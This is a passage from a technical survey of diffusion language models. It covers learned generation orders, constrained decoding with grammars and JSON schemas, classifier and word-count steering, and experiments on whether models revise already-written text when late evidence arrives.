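This is one chosen example, and it does not separate the effect of generation order from the effect of revision. DiffusionGemma produced an answer before the reasoning, as early as Gemma 4 did, and then changed it. A masked diffusion model that had committed −1 at the first step would have had to keep it.

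### Learning the order

If confidence is a poor guide to the best path, a system might learn a better one. Hong, Lee and Ye (2026), in *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond*, train the order together with the model, which they call LoMDM. Standard masked diffusion blanks every position with the same probability $t$. LoMDM blanks position $i$ with probability

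$$t^{\,e_i}, \qquad e_i = 0.7 + 0.65\,s_i$$

where a small network sets the score $s_i$ after looking at the whole text. At $t = 0.25$, a position with an exponent of 1 is blank a quarter of the time and one with an exponent of 0.5 half of the time. When the process runs backwards to write text, positions with larger exponents therefore tend to fill earlier.

The finished text isn't available during generation, so a second small network estimates the scores from the unfinished text. The loss has one term for wrong tokens, which gives more weight to positions that are filled early, and another for differences between the two networks' scores. The first term encourages an order that starts with tokens the model predicts well, and the second keeps the order predictable from unfinished text.

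On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, LoMDM had a perplexity of 20.4, compared with 23.2 for standard masked diffusion, 20.7 for block diffusion with blocks of four tokens and 17.5 for an autoregressive model. It closed about half of the gap between standard masked diffusion and the autoregressive model. It also matched the standard model's perplexity after 180,000 training steps instead of a million.

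Hong and colleagues then switched off the learned order during generation and measured the samples' perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model. With 1,024 steps, perplexity rose from 38.9 to 44.4, slightly worse than the 42.6 of standard masked diffusion. The learned order therefore helps during generation as well as in training. But the learned scores correlate with how well the network can predict each token, so LoMDM has largely learned to generate the easy tokens first. It doesn't test whether a less obvious order would be better.

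Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DPRM*, test that more directly by learning from the quality of finished outputs. Their method leaves the model alone and adjusts only the ranking of positions. It keeps a table of past commitments, grouped by how far the run had progressed and how confident the model was, and records the final reward of each run. The score for position $i$ is

$$g_i = \log \psi_i + \beta \hat{R}_i$$

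where $\psi_i$ is the model's confidence, $\hat{R}_i$ is the typical reward of past commitments in the same group and $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts. If moderately confident choices early in a run have tended to end well, the method makes more of them. Where the table has too few entries, the ranking falls back on confidence.

The gains are modest. The method raised a small model's GSM8K accuracy from 30.1 percent in confidence order to 34.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 6.9 points for the improvement. On a 16-billion-parameter LLaDA 2.0 with a search procedure, accuracy rose from 82.4 to 83.9 percent, but average network passes rose from 609 to 1,071. Bu and colleagues gave the confidence-only version a larger budget on 250 of the questions, and it still scored lower.

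The small model's runs also became less sequential. The share of steps that went back to an earlier blank rose from 21.6 to 27.7 percent, and the first number appeared slightly later. An example from a model that answers questions about pictures shows why this can help. When asked how many traffic cones were in a photograph, the confidence-first version filled in the digit 1 first and ended up with the wrong answer, 10. The reward-guided version filled in the word "cone" first and then the correct number.

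Entropy-based and random orders jumped around even more than the reward-guided order but were less accurate, so disorder alone did not help. However, Bu and colleagues compared their method mainly with confidence-first order, so the results show that the learned order can improve on confidence-first order, but not that it beats strict left-to-right order.

### The conditions under which each order wins

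Free order helps most clearly when the best order varies from text to text and the decoding rule can identify it. Logic puzzles meet both conditions, at least with the margin rule. Free order also helps when a format puts the conclusion before the reasons for it, as long as the conclusion is visibly harder for the model to predict than the reasons. It also suits filling gaps in an existing text, where there is useful context on both sides. *Set Diffusion*, which lets a model fill flexible groups of positions while keeping an exact cache, fills such gaps better than block diffusion.

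Left-to-right order works better than free order when each step builds on the one before and the aim is to collect many different attempts, especially in reinforcement learning on math and code. When the aim is a single answer to the same kind of problem, the better order depends on the model. LLaDA does slightly better in free order within small blocks, but the three block diffusion models that Hou and Kwok tested did better from left to right.

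DiffusionGemma scores higher in autoregressive mode than in diffusion mode, but the gap varies widely. On AIME 2026, a set of competition math problems, it scores 84.2 percent in autoregressive mode and 69.1 percent in diffusion mode. On GSM8K, the scores are 96.6 and 96.3 percent. Generation order may explain little of the gap, because the modes also differ in parallelism and autoregressive mode gives longer responses.

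The most useful missing experiment would compare a learned, reward-guided order with strict left-to-right order over a hundred or more attempts. If the learned order produced as many solutions as left-to-right, the trap would come from confidence-first decoding, and developers could keep free order for training as well.

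## Controlling the output with fixed text, grammars and guidance

A user might want a text to put the answer before the reasoning, end with a given sentence, parse as valid JSON or suit a young reader. Controllability is how reliably a system can impose such a property, and how much quality the text loses as a result. The definition includes quality because a system that answers every prompt with the same polite sentence has perfect control over politeness but is useless.

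### Fixed text

The most direct demand is for particular words in particular places. In masked diffusion, the user writes those tokens onto the canvas before decoding starts and leaves blanks everywhere else. The chain rule works in any order, so it can begin with the fixed tokens $x^F$ and continue with the rest, $x^R$:

$$p(x) = p(x^F)\,p(x^R \mid x^F)$$

The network learns during training to predict blanks from any set of visible tokens. So if its predictions were perfect and it filled one blank at a time, it would sample the rest of the text with the correct probabilities given the fixed tokens, wherever they are.

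A left-to-right model has no such direct route. To choose token $i$ in view of a phrase $s$ that must appear later, it needs

$$p(x^i \mid x^{<i}, s) \;\propto\; p(x^i \mid x^{<i})\; p(s \mid x^{\le i})$$

The model supplies the first factor in one pass. The second is the probability that $s$ will appear in the required place, which is a sum over everything that could come in between. For example, in "The ___ ___ milk", the model might give "cat" 0.3 and "train" 0.7 as the second word, and the fourth word might be "milk" in 10 percent of texts that begin "The cat" and 1 percent of those that begin "The train". The weights are then 0.03 and 0.007, so "cat" should have a probability of 81 percent. But calculating the 10 percent means trying every possible third word. With a gap of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{50}$ ways to fill it.

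Developers get around this by training autoregressive models to fill in the middle, with the text after the gap supplied as part of the input. This works well for one gap, but several gaps are hard for left-to-right models. In *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) removed random spans from C++ solutions and had five such models restore them. The largest, with 33 billion parameters, produced valid code 93 percent of the time with one gap, 66 percent with two and 36 percent with three. The share that passed the tests fell from 70 to 30 to 13 percent. They did not run the same test on diffusion models, so the results don't show that diffusion models would handle several gaps better.

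For a diffusion model, the main difficulty is length. A required ending has to go at a specific position, which fixes the number of tokens before it. In a JSON template, the user has to guess how many blanks each value needs. If an age gets three blanks and needs only one, the model can fill the others with spaces, which JSON ignores outside quotation marks but treats as part of the value inside them. If there are too few blanks, the value doesn't fit.

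EOS causes a related problem. LLaDA tends to write EOS from the right end of the canvas backwards. Fixed text at that end should make this less likely, but the model can still place an EOS inside a gap, which leaves the required ending after the end of the answer. A common shortcut, used for example in *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), sets every position after an EOS to EOS, which would erase the required ending.

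Fixed text also helps only if it is on the canvas. A block diffusion model can't use a required ending until it reaches the block that contains it. DiffusionGemma's canvas holds 256 tokens, so the model would generate most of a long report without access to the closing sentence, unless the prompt also quotes it. Its sampler replaces the tokens it hasn't accepted with random ones, so a system would have to restore the fixed tokens after every step.

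Google DeepMind reports two cases in which DiffusionGemma finished a tightly constrained text very quickly. In both, the constraint came from the prompt, not from fixed tokens on the canvas. One prompt gave a short self-introduction and a JSON schema with five required fields to fill from it. The first pass got the object mostly right, with a mean token probability of 0.83, but garbled one hobby as "bakingaking sourdough". The second pass corrected it and raised the mean to 1.00. The other prompt contained a short Python function with a bug. Counting the even numbers in a list used them up, so the function had none left to return. DiffusionGemma produced the corrected function in three steps, since it could copy nearly all of it from the prompt.

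An autoregressive model needs one pass per token, even when copying text. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, raises this to about 3 to 6 tokens per pass, according to Google DeepMind. The two cases are hand-picked examples of speed and don't show how often the model's JSON is valid.

### Grammars

A grammar sets rules for how words combine without fixing the words themselves. It might allow all JSON objects with certain fields, or all C++ programs that parse. Enforcing a grammar on an autoregressive model is fairly easy. A parser reads the text so far and works out which tokens could come next, and the system sets the probability of all others to zero. This relies on the model adding one token at a time to a text without gaps, but a diffusion model can add several tokens at once and leave gaps between them.

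Tokens committed in the same step can clash, as "New" and "Angeles" did. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-token number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is allowed in either position, but a system that fills the two positions independently can write "..". Banning invalid tokens one position at a time doesn't prevent this, because neither full stop is invalid by itself.

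Gaps in the canvas are a separate problem because a parser must determine whether they can all be filled so that the whole text is valid, and what fills one gap may affect what is allowed in the others. For a prefix, the parser only has to determine whether some valid continuation exists.

#### Choosing the best valid text

*DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) resolves the conflict for rules that can be written as regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns. Any such rule can be turned into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads tokens. The machine is in a "live" state if the text so far can still become valid.

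DINGO goes through the block from left to right and keeps, for each state $q$, the probability of the best token sequence that leads there:

$$W(i,q) = \max_{q'}\Big[\,W(i-1,q')\cdot \max_{v\,:\,q'\to q}\, p_i(v)\Big]$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the network's probability for token $v$ at position $i$, and the inner maximum runs over the tokens that take the machine from $q'$ to $q$. At the end of the block, DINGO picks the live state with the highest $W$ and traces back the sequence that led to it. It treats the blanks that the system leaves open as wildcards that can lead to any state one token away.

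Suppose the number must contain a full stop. In the first position, the network gives the full stop a probability of 0.6 and "1" a probability of 0.4. In the second, it gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Taking the top token in each position gives "..", which is invalid. A greedy method that fixes the full stop in the first position and then removes invalid tokens gets ".1", with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. DINGO compares whole sequences and finds "1.", with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

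The table shows how often four models produced JSON that fitted a given schema, in percent, with 128 tokens and 64 steps.

| Model | Unconstrained | Greedy constraint | DINGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Base | 57 | 80 | 100 |
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 87 | 78 | 100 |
| Dream 7B Base | 15 | 23 | 100 |
| Dream 7B Instruct | 85 | 30 | 100 |

The greedy method made both instruction-tuned models worse, and Dream much worse. Suresh and colleagues explain that the method can begin a valid object without completing it. DINGO added about a tenth of a second or less to runs of five to seven seconds.

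These figures measure only whether the object fits the schema, and its values may still be wrong. On math problems that ask for a formula, DINGO raised the share of readable answers from 33–61 percent to 100 percent, but the share of correct answers rose by only 4 to 13 points, to 23–36 percent.

Dang and Ermon extended the approach from finding the single best sequence to sampling valid sequences in proportion to their probability. In the example, the sampler writes "1." with probability 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18) = 0.61 and ".1" with probability 0.39. At each step it draws a valid text for the whole canvas but commits only part of it, so the remaining positions can always be filled to complete a valid text. On BFCL-Live, a test of calling software functions with the right arguments, this raised Dream's accuracy from 63.9 to 71.5 percent when the system always took the most likely text, and from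 22.3 to 69.0 percent with random sampling.

The method also changes the generation order. Dang and Ermon rank positions by their probability under the constraint, not by the network's raw probability. In the example, the probability of "1" in the first position rises from 0.4 to 0.61. If the grammar allows only one token at a position, that token's constrained probability is 1, however low the network's raw probability for it. This implies that a confidence-first rule would commit such tokens immediately, such as an opening brace and the first field name. Later field names may have to wait, since their positions depend on the length of the values before them.

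#### Nested structures and gaps of unknown length

Programming languages allow brackets nested to any depth, which context-free grammars can describe but finite automata can't. Mündler and colleagues built the first method that enforces context-free grammars on diffusion models. It treats each run of blanks as a gap that can hold any text, so a canvas such as "int ___ { ___ 2; }" describes a set of possible programs. The method then checks whether any of them is valid C++. In this case, "int main() { return 2; }" is. If a new token would leave no valid program, the system rejects it and draws another. After 100 rejections, it stops sampling from the model and fills the gaps with a random valid completion.

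Even reading the tokens is harder when there are gaps. A "2" after a blank could be the end of the number 12 or of the name x2, so the method has to keep track of both possibilities.

The table shows the range, in percent, across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models generated 256 tokens in 32 steps. SMILES is a notation for chemical molecules, and "correct" means the code passed its tests or the output matched a reference answer.

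| Task | Valid, unconstrained | Valid, rejection only | Valid, with random completion | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, with random completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 11–41 | 19–59 | 99–100 | 4–13 | 5–15 |
| JSON | 23–78 | 45–89 | 100 | 7–44 | 14–49 |
| SMILES | 58–73 | 91–95 | 99–100 | 1–3 | 1–3 |

Nearly all the final C++ programs parse, but at most 15 percent pass their tests. Much of this syntactic validity comes from the random completions, which guarantee correct syntax but are unrelated to the task.

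The method's weakness is that it assumes a gap can hold text of any length. Zhang and colleagues describe a canvas in which a model writing C code has produced "for (", one blank and ")". A "for" loop in C needs two semicolons between the brackets, which can't fit in one blank, but a check that ignores the size of the gap accepts the canvas. In one of their runs, the older method got stuck with one blank left where a variable name, a bracket and a semicolon were still missing.

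Their own method, LAVE, uses the predictions that the network already makes for every blank. When the model proposes a token, LAVE draws on those predictions to fill the blanks to its left in up to ten ways, and an ordinary parser checks each result. LAVE accepts the token if at least one result could be the beginning of a valid program. After five failed proposals in a row, it writes the last filling that passed the check onto the canvas and continues from there. On C++, with a single attempt, 74.2 percent of LLaDA's outputs were valid without constraints, 86.1 percent with the method of Mündler and colleagues, and 90.9 percent with LAVE. For Dream, the figures were 76.2, 87.6 and 96.0 percent.

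The outputs that were still invalid with LAVE had all used up every position on the canvas, typically because the model kept repeating itself. Java was the hardest of the five formats, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to long programs that didn't fit into 256 tokens.

#### Parallelism causes most of the invalid output

How much a grammar helps depends heavily on how many tokens the model commits at once. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of steps for Dream on a JSON task with a 256-token canvas. The table gives percentages for single attempts.

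| Steps | Tokens per step | Valid, unconstrained | Valid, LAVE | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, LAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 7.8 | 76.3 | 1.1 | 20.4 |
| 32 | 8 | 21.0 | 91.7 | 7.4 | 32.2 |
| 64 | 4 | 63.6 | 97.2 | 40.4 | 46.6 |
| 128 | 2 | 86.8 | 99.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| 256 | 1 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 54.8 | 54.8 |

At one token per step, Dream almost always writes valid JSON without help, and the grammar doesn't increase the share of correct answers. So most of the errors here come from writing tokens in parallel rather than from freedom of order. The grammar lets a system write faster before quality collapses, but it doesn't make the answers reliable. At sixteen tokens per step, three quarters of the outputs are valid but only a fifth are correct. Parallelism also explains why Mündler and colleagues, who used eight tokens per step, started from such low validity.

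A developer could avoid the problem of gaps by forcing the diffusion model to write from left to right and using an ordinary parser. Zhang and colleagues tested this on C++, where it raised Dream's validity from 76.2 to 83.1 percent but lowered LLaDA's from 74.2 to 66.3 percent. The share of C++ problems that LLaDA solved at least once in ten attempts also fell, from 24.9 to 16.2 percent. *The Flexibility Trap*, by contrast, found that left-to-right order solved more Python problems given many attempts. The two results may be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves much less room for variety than the 0.6 used in the other study. With forced order and a grammar, LLaDA solved almost as many C++ problems in one attempt (15.7 percent) as in ten, so its attempts must have been nearly identical.

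#### Field order in JSON

Most JSON schemas allow fields in any order, but many constrained decoders require a particular one. To accept any order, an automaton has to track which fields the text already contains. With $k$ required fields there are $2^k$ possible sets, so 20 fields need more than a million states. Earlier exact methods therefore fixed one order in advance.

*DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) stores the list of written fields outside the automaton and updates it while checking the canvas, so 20 fields need only 20 bits of memory. On BFCL, the broader set of function-calling tests, DiffusionGemma's accuracy was 37.27 percent when the fields had to follow a fixed order and 81.56 percent when they could appear in any order.

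The fixed order here is the order of the text on the page rather than the order of generation, but it shows how much harm an unnecessary constraint can do. Both versions restrict the model to valid JSON, but the fixed order also excludes valid objects that the model would have been more likely to generate.

### Guidance

Grammars work for properties that a program can check exactly. Suresh and colleagues give toxicity as an example of a property that no formal language captures, and the same is true of politeness and reading level. For these, a system can use guidance, which shifts the model's probabilities to make the property more likely but can't guarantee it.

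Let $x$ be a text, or one candidate token, and let $y$ be the statement that the output has the desired property. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

The language model supplies $p(x)$, and a classifier supplies $p(y \mid x)$, the probability that $x$ has the property. The denominator is the same for every $x$, so it only rescales the result. To push harder, one raises the classifier's factor to a power $g$, the guidance strength:

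$$p_g(x \mid y) \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^{g}$$

With $g = 0$ the model is unchanged, and $g = 1$ is Bayes' rule. Higher values exaggerate the classifier's preferences.

Suppose three tokens have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the classifier gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. For $g = 1$, the products are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.09, and dividing by their sum, 0.36, gives 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. For $g = 2$, the products are 0.024, 0.075 and 0.081, which sum to 0.18.

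| | $g = 0$ | $g = 1$ | $g = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A (classifier 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Token B (classifier 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Token C (classifier 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Average classifier score | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Divergence from the base model (nats) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

The last row is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a proxy for lost quality. Each increase in $g$ raises the average score by 0.14, but the first adds 0.17 nats of divergence and the second adds 0.44, so the same gain in control brings more divergence as guidance gets stronger.

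Applying this to a diffusion model is difficult because the classifier has to score a mostly blank canvas, and a classifier trained on finished text was not trained on such input. Scoring every candidate separately is also far too slow, because 32 blanks and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens make 3.2 million candidates per step.

Diffusion-LM, a 2022 model, avoided the second difficulty by working with continuous vectors instead of tokens. A classifier's gradient, which gives the direction in which its score rises fastest, can then move all the vectors at once. But the system has to round the vectors to real tokens, and Google DeepMind notes that vectors in continuous models often drift into regions that match no sensible word. Cao and colleagues add that this kind of soft control can't guarantee valid syntax.

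Later work brought guidance to models that denoise tokens directly. One version keeps the classifier. Another, classifier-free guidance, replaces it with a second prediction from the language model itself. By Bayes' rule, $p(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid y)/p(x)$, and substituting this gives

$$p_g(x \mid y) \;\propto\; p(x)^{1-g}\,p(x \mid y)^{g}$$

The system runs the network once with the request in its input and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

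#### Steering with word counts

An and Han (2026), in *DLM-SWAI*, use a much simpler signal. They start from texts with labels, for example elementary, intermediate and advanced versions of the same articles. For each token $v$ they calculate a score $s(v)$, which measures how much more common it is in the target class than in the others. The score is a difference of log odds divided by its standard error, so a rare word doesn't get an extreme value by chance. At each step, the system adds a multiple of the score to the network's raw score $z_i(v)$ for that token at every blank in the current block:

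$$\tilde z_i(v) = z_i(v) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\big(s(v), -\tau, \tau\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength and $\tau$ limits the influence of any single token. Within that limit, adding to a token's raw score multiplies its probability, before rescaling, by $e^{\lambda s(v)}$. This is the guidance formula again, with a crude classifier that judges each token without its context, so "good" gets the same score after "very" as after "not".

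An and Han compared the method with asking for the property in the prompt and with activation steering, which changes the network's internal states. The table shows the percentage of outputs that a judge model, GPT-5 mini, assigned to the intended class. Both tasks have three classes.

| Task and model | Prompt | Activation steering | DLM-SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level, LLaDA | 34.9 | 40.5 | 56.5 |
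| Reading level, Dream | 30.5 | 25.6 | 65.5 |
| Politeness, LLaDA | 63.2 | 31.0 | 64.0 |
| Politeness, Dream | 52.6 | 42.5 | 60.5 |

The gains on reading level are large, and the judge is fairly reliable on it, agreeing with the original labels on 89 percent of the texts. On politeness it agreed on only 72 percent, so the difference of less than a point for LLaDA is not meaningful. An and Han link the success of steering to how strongly individual words signal a class. This fits these results, because simple texts use simple words, while politeness depends more on how a request is phrased. They also found that stronger steering made the text less fluent, as the guidance formula suggests.

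#### Steering with a reference text

Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, steer with an example instead of word counts. The user supplies a reference text with the desired property, such as an enthusiastic review. At each steered step, the system blanks out as much of the reference as is still blank on the canvas and runs both through the network. In certain layers, it then moves the canvas's internal states $h_x$ towards the reference's states $h_y$:

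$$h_x \leftarrow h_x + \alpha\,\big(A(h_y) - A(h_x)\big)$$

$A$ averages the states over a window of neighbouring positions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The averaging is meant to remove features specific to single words and keep those the words share, such as sentiment, so that the model picks up the tone of the reference without copying its wording. If the reference is shorter than the canvas, the system stretches its signal and varies the strength in waves to avoid repeating the same effect everywhere.

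Avrahami and Nachmani tested ILRR on sentiment, toxicity and topic, using LLaDA and a smaller masked diffusion model. The share of outputs with the intended property was 10 to 60 percentage points higher than with other methods that used similar amounts of compute. ILRR needs one extra pass per step, which can run in parallel with the normal one. Activation steering did poorly in An and Han's comparison, but they did not test ILRR.

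### How steering and generation order affect each other

In masked diffusion, a steering signal can affect a word only before the system commits it. An autoregressive model has the same limit, but its developer knows when each position will come up. In a diffusion model, the timing depends on the model's confidence. Most models lean towards left to right, so the opening words are usually committed early, and a signal that starts late will miss properties that depend on them, such as a polite form of address. Tone can probably be steered for longer, because adjectives, which often carry it, tended to come late in LLaDA 2.0's answers to knowledge questions. This is an inference from measurements of order, as those experiments didn't involve steering.

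Steering can also change the order in which blanks are filled. Suppose one blank has "use" and "utilize" at 0.5 each, and another has "the" at 0.7. A confidence-first rule fills in "the" first. If we steer towards simple language by multiplying the weight of "use" by 4, its probability rises to 0.8 and its blank goes first. But if the model had preferred "utilize" by 0.8 to 0.2, the same bias would bring both words to 0.5, and the system would fill that blank after "the" instead of before it. Steering that agrees with the model therefore makes the system fill a blank earlier, while steering against it can delay the blank until more of the surrounding text is in place.

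This effect is built into DLM-SWAI, which ranks positions by the steered probabilities. An and Han argue that it strengthens the method, because steered words placed early become context for the rest. One could measure its contribution by choosing tokens from the steered probabilities but ranking positions by the original ones. *Early Decisions Matter* did the reverse with EOS, lowering its score when ranking positions but not when choosing tokens. ILRR should also shift the order, since it changes predictions at every position, but the direction of the shift is harder to predict.

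Fixed text changes the order differently. With a prompt on the left and a required ending on the right, confidence-first decoding should work inwards from both ends, as in the toy chain with two known tokens. It would fill the middle last, where the two halves have to meet in exactly the space that remains. If the gap is the wrong length, errors would therefore tend to appear in the middle, whereas strict left-to-right decoding would tend to produce them just before the required ending.

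DiffusionGemma allows more steering late in generation because its tokens can change until the canvas is finished. A steering signal applied at the tenth step can still change a word accepted at the second. However, an answer that has already settled may not change, even when later text contradicts it.

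## Whether text already written can still be revised

A diffusion model can settle its answer while the answer position is still blank. Suppose a model is working out where a film's director was born. It hasn't filled in the answer, but the reasoning before it already reads "the director grew up in Italy, where she was born". If a system now adds a document to the canvas showing that she was born in Spain, the model may still fill in "Italy" to match the reasoning. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, measured how large the gap can be between having positions left to fill and still being able to change the answer. Their result applies to decoding that never changes a committed token, which is one of several ways to treat such tokens.

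### What a decoder can change

In ordinary masked decoding, the model never revises a token once it has committed it. LLaDA, Dream and iLLaDA work this way by default, so a wrong token influences every later prediction until the run ends.

Remasking returns a committed position to the blank state, and the network predicts it again with whatever text has appeared in the meantime. The hard part is choosing the position. The masked loss covers only blanks, so ordinary training gives the network no practice in judging tokens it can see. Liao and Li mention two answers to this problem. RemeDi trains a policy that picks the positions to reopen, while CoRe needs no training and looks for tokens that depend on a fragile context. (Some safety methods use remasking to remove harmful text.)

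Token editing replaces one token directly with another. In LLaDA 2.1, Bie and colleagues use two confidence thresholds. Let $v^i$ be the most likely token at position $i$ and $p^i$ its probability. The update is

$$x^i \leftarrow v^i \quad\text{if}\quad \begin{cases} x^i \text{ is blank and } p^i > \tau_{\text{mask}}, \text{ or}\\ x^i \text{ is a different token and } p^i > \tau_{\text{edit}}. \end{cases}$$

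Suppose the canvas reads "The cat drank seven" and $\tau_{\text{edit}} = 0.9$. If the network gives "milk" a probability of 0.95 in the last position, "milk" replaces "seven". If the probability is 0.6, "seven" stays, even though "milk" is the most likely token. To make these probabilities meaningful, Bie and colleagues trained the model on random wrong tokens as well as blanks. They had noticed that errors on the canvas make a diffusion model less confident in later steps, which slows it down, so editing helps speed as well as accuracy.

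Uniform diffusion allows more revision, since any token can change, but DiffusionGemma freezes each canvas once it is finished. LLaDA 2.1, another block model, has an optional mode that edits earlier blocks based on newer ones. Bie and colleagues report that this mode gives better scores, most clearly on reasoning and coding, but is modestly slower.

Replacing tokens one for one is clumsy when the correction has a different length. To put "warm" before "milk" in "The cat drank milk and slept", a model that can only replace tokens has to rewrite "milk", "and" and "slept" one place further right. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) adds deletion and insertion symbols to the vocabulary. If the network predicts the insertion symbol at "milk", the system puts a new blank in front of it, which the next round can fill with "warm". inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash*, the 100-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA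 2.1, has similar controls. It runs at roughly twice the speed of a comparable autoregressive model, Ling-2.6-flash, and scores higher on three of eight agentic benchmarks and lower on five, though those scores don't isolate the effect of insertion and deletion.

A model that can change any token may still fail to identify which ones need changing. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) trained a model to keep, substitute, insert or delete the tokens of an existing program. On CanItEdit, a benchmark of requested code changes, the model solved 5.2 percent of the tasks on the first attempt, and half its outputs had syntax errors. An earlier diagnostic under a different protocol suggests that the difficulty lies in locating the edits. The model got about 30 percent of them exactly right when the locations were provided, and about 0 percent when it had to choose the insertion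 points.

### How often models revise accepted tokens

Models that can revise their text rarely do so, at least on code. In *Blurring the Block Boundaries*, Mann, Fhima and colleagues (2026) ran DiffusionGemma and the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA 2.1 on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval+. For each position, they compared the first token the sampler accepted with the token in the finished block. They also tested a faster method that starts drafting the next block before the current one is complete, and counted changes to those early drafts separately.

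| Model | Tokens, normal decoding | Changed after first acceptance | Changed, early drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 237,496 | 0.27% | 1.98% |
| LLaDA 2.1 16B | 51,520 | 2.80% | 4.29% |

That comes to about 4 changed tokens per problem for DiffusionGemma, whose responses averaged about 1,450 tokens, and about 9 for LLaDA 2.1, whose responses averaged about 310. The acceptance rules probably explain part of the difference. DiffusionGemma's entropy limit is strict, whereas LLaDA 2.1 ran with a confidence threshold of 0.7 and so had more doubtful tokens to correct.

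Asaria and colleagues counted 7.5 withdrawals per response in DiffusionGemma, but a withdrawal is not the same as a change in Mann and colleagues' measure. A position that loses its token and later gets the same token back counts as a withdrawal but not as a change. The tasks also differed, so the two figures can't be converted into each other.

Neither count includes predictions that changed before the sampler accepted them. The published trace in Google DeepMind's arithmetic example showed DiffusionGemma's leading predictions, so the sampler may never have accepted the initial −1. A low revision rate could mean that nearly all the accepted tokens were right, or that the model didn't change the wrong ones.

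DiffusionGemma wrote the early drafts while the text before them was still unsettled, and it later changed them seven times as often as normal tokens. So revision does respond to a change in context. But the context changed little in these runs, because the preceding block was mostly complete when drafting began. Revising in response to evidence that contradicts the whole line of reasoning is a much harder test.

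### Evidence that arrives late

Liao and Li ran that test on Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA, using a decoding method that doesn't revise text by itself. They began with 50 arithmetic problems, each a chain of eight operations with four answer options, and varied the step at which a helpful intermediate result appeared on the canvas.

In Dream, the answer was still blank in 78 percent of runs at step 2 and in 16 percent at step 20. Over the same range, the benefit of correct evidence fell from 36 percentage points to zero. LLaDA had already filled in its answer in 78 percent of runs by step 2. Across both models, 395 answers were filled in before the evidence was added, and none of them changed. When the answer was still blank, correct evidence raised accuracy by 33.7 points in Dream but lowered it by 11.9 points in LLaDA, so a blank answer did not guarantee that the evidence would help.

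The main experiment asked what else has to be open. It used 150 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Each had four options, and the prompt mentioned a wrong one as an unverified belief of the user. The model wrote a rationale of 64 tokens and then a single letter. A reserved slot in front of the rationale stayed empty until step 20 of 32. The experimenters then filled it with one of three texts:

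- the correct supporting passage
- the same passage with the right answer swapped for the wrong option from the prompt
- a notice that no verified passage was available.

At step 24, they either left the canvas unchanged, blanked the answer (an "answer reset"), or blanked both the answer and the rationale (a "path reset"). After either reset, the model completed the rationale before it chose a letter. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across the three models.

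| Evidence | No reset | Answer reopened | Answer and rationale reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.3 | 55.6 | 96.7 |
| Corrupted | 41.3 | 37.1 | 8.7 |
| Absent | 41.3 | 42.0 | 33.6 |

The first column is constant because every model had settled on its answer letter before step 20. Reopening only the answer helped a little, but with correct evidence the model produced the same letter again in 72 percent of cases. Reopening the rationale as well raised accuracy to 96.7 percent.

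After a path reset, the models follow the passage even when it is wrong. The second row shows that with the corrupted passage, they chose the planted wrong option 90 percent of the time. The 96.7 percent with the correct passage shows that the models use the passage once their earlier text is cleared, but it doesn't measure reasoning skill, because every correct passage contains the answer word for word.

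Liao and Li summarize the effect of the rationale as +49.6 points, which is more than the 41.1 points between 55.6 and 96.7. A path reset makes the model regenerate more text than an answer reset, and that could change accuracy even without any evidence. They therefore subtract the same difference measured with absent evidence:

$$(96.7 - 55.6) - (33.6 - 42.0) = 41.1 - (-8.4) = 49.5$$

The unrounded data give 49.6 points, with a 95 percent interval of 44.0 to 54.9. This is higher than the 41.1-point gain with evidence because rewriting the rationale without evidence lowered the score by 8.4 points, and subtracting a loss increases the estimate. The 49.6 is a causal estimate of how much more the rationale reset helps when there is evidence to learn from. Someone deciding whether to use the method would care about the 41.1.

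All of these results are at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most likely token. The effect persists with random sampling but is much smaller. On a set of 50 questions, the corresponding effect in Dream and LLaDA was 13.8 points at temperature one, compared with about 60 at temperature zero.

### What the old rationale does

A path reset removes everything the model has written, so the experiment above can't show whether the rationale's content matters or only its presence. Liao and Li tested this by moving rationales between runs on the same question. They kept the receiving run's evidence, blanked its answer, and replaced its rationale with one from a run given different evidence. The evidence arrived at step 2, early enough to shape the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

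| Rationale on the canvas | Run with correct evidence | Run with corrupted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 70.4 | 29.1 |
| From a run without evidence | 61.8 | 35.1 |
| From a run with the opposite evidence | 54.0 | 48.2 |
| The same opposite rationale, shuffled | 86.2 | 23.8 |
| None (all blank) | 96.9 | 9.1 |

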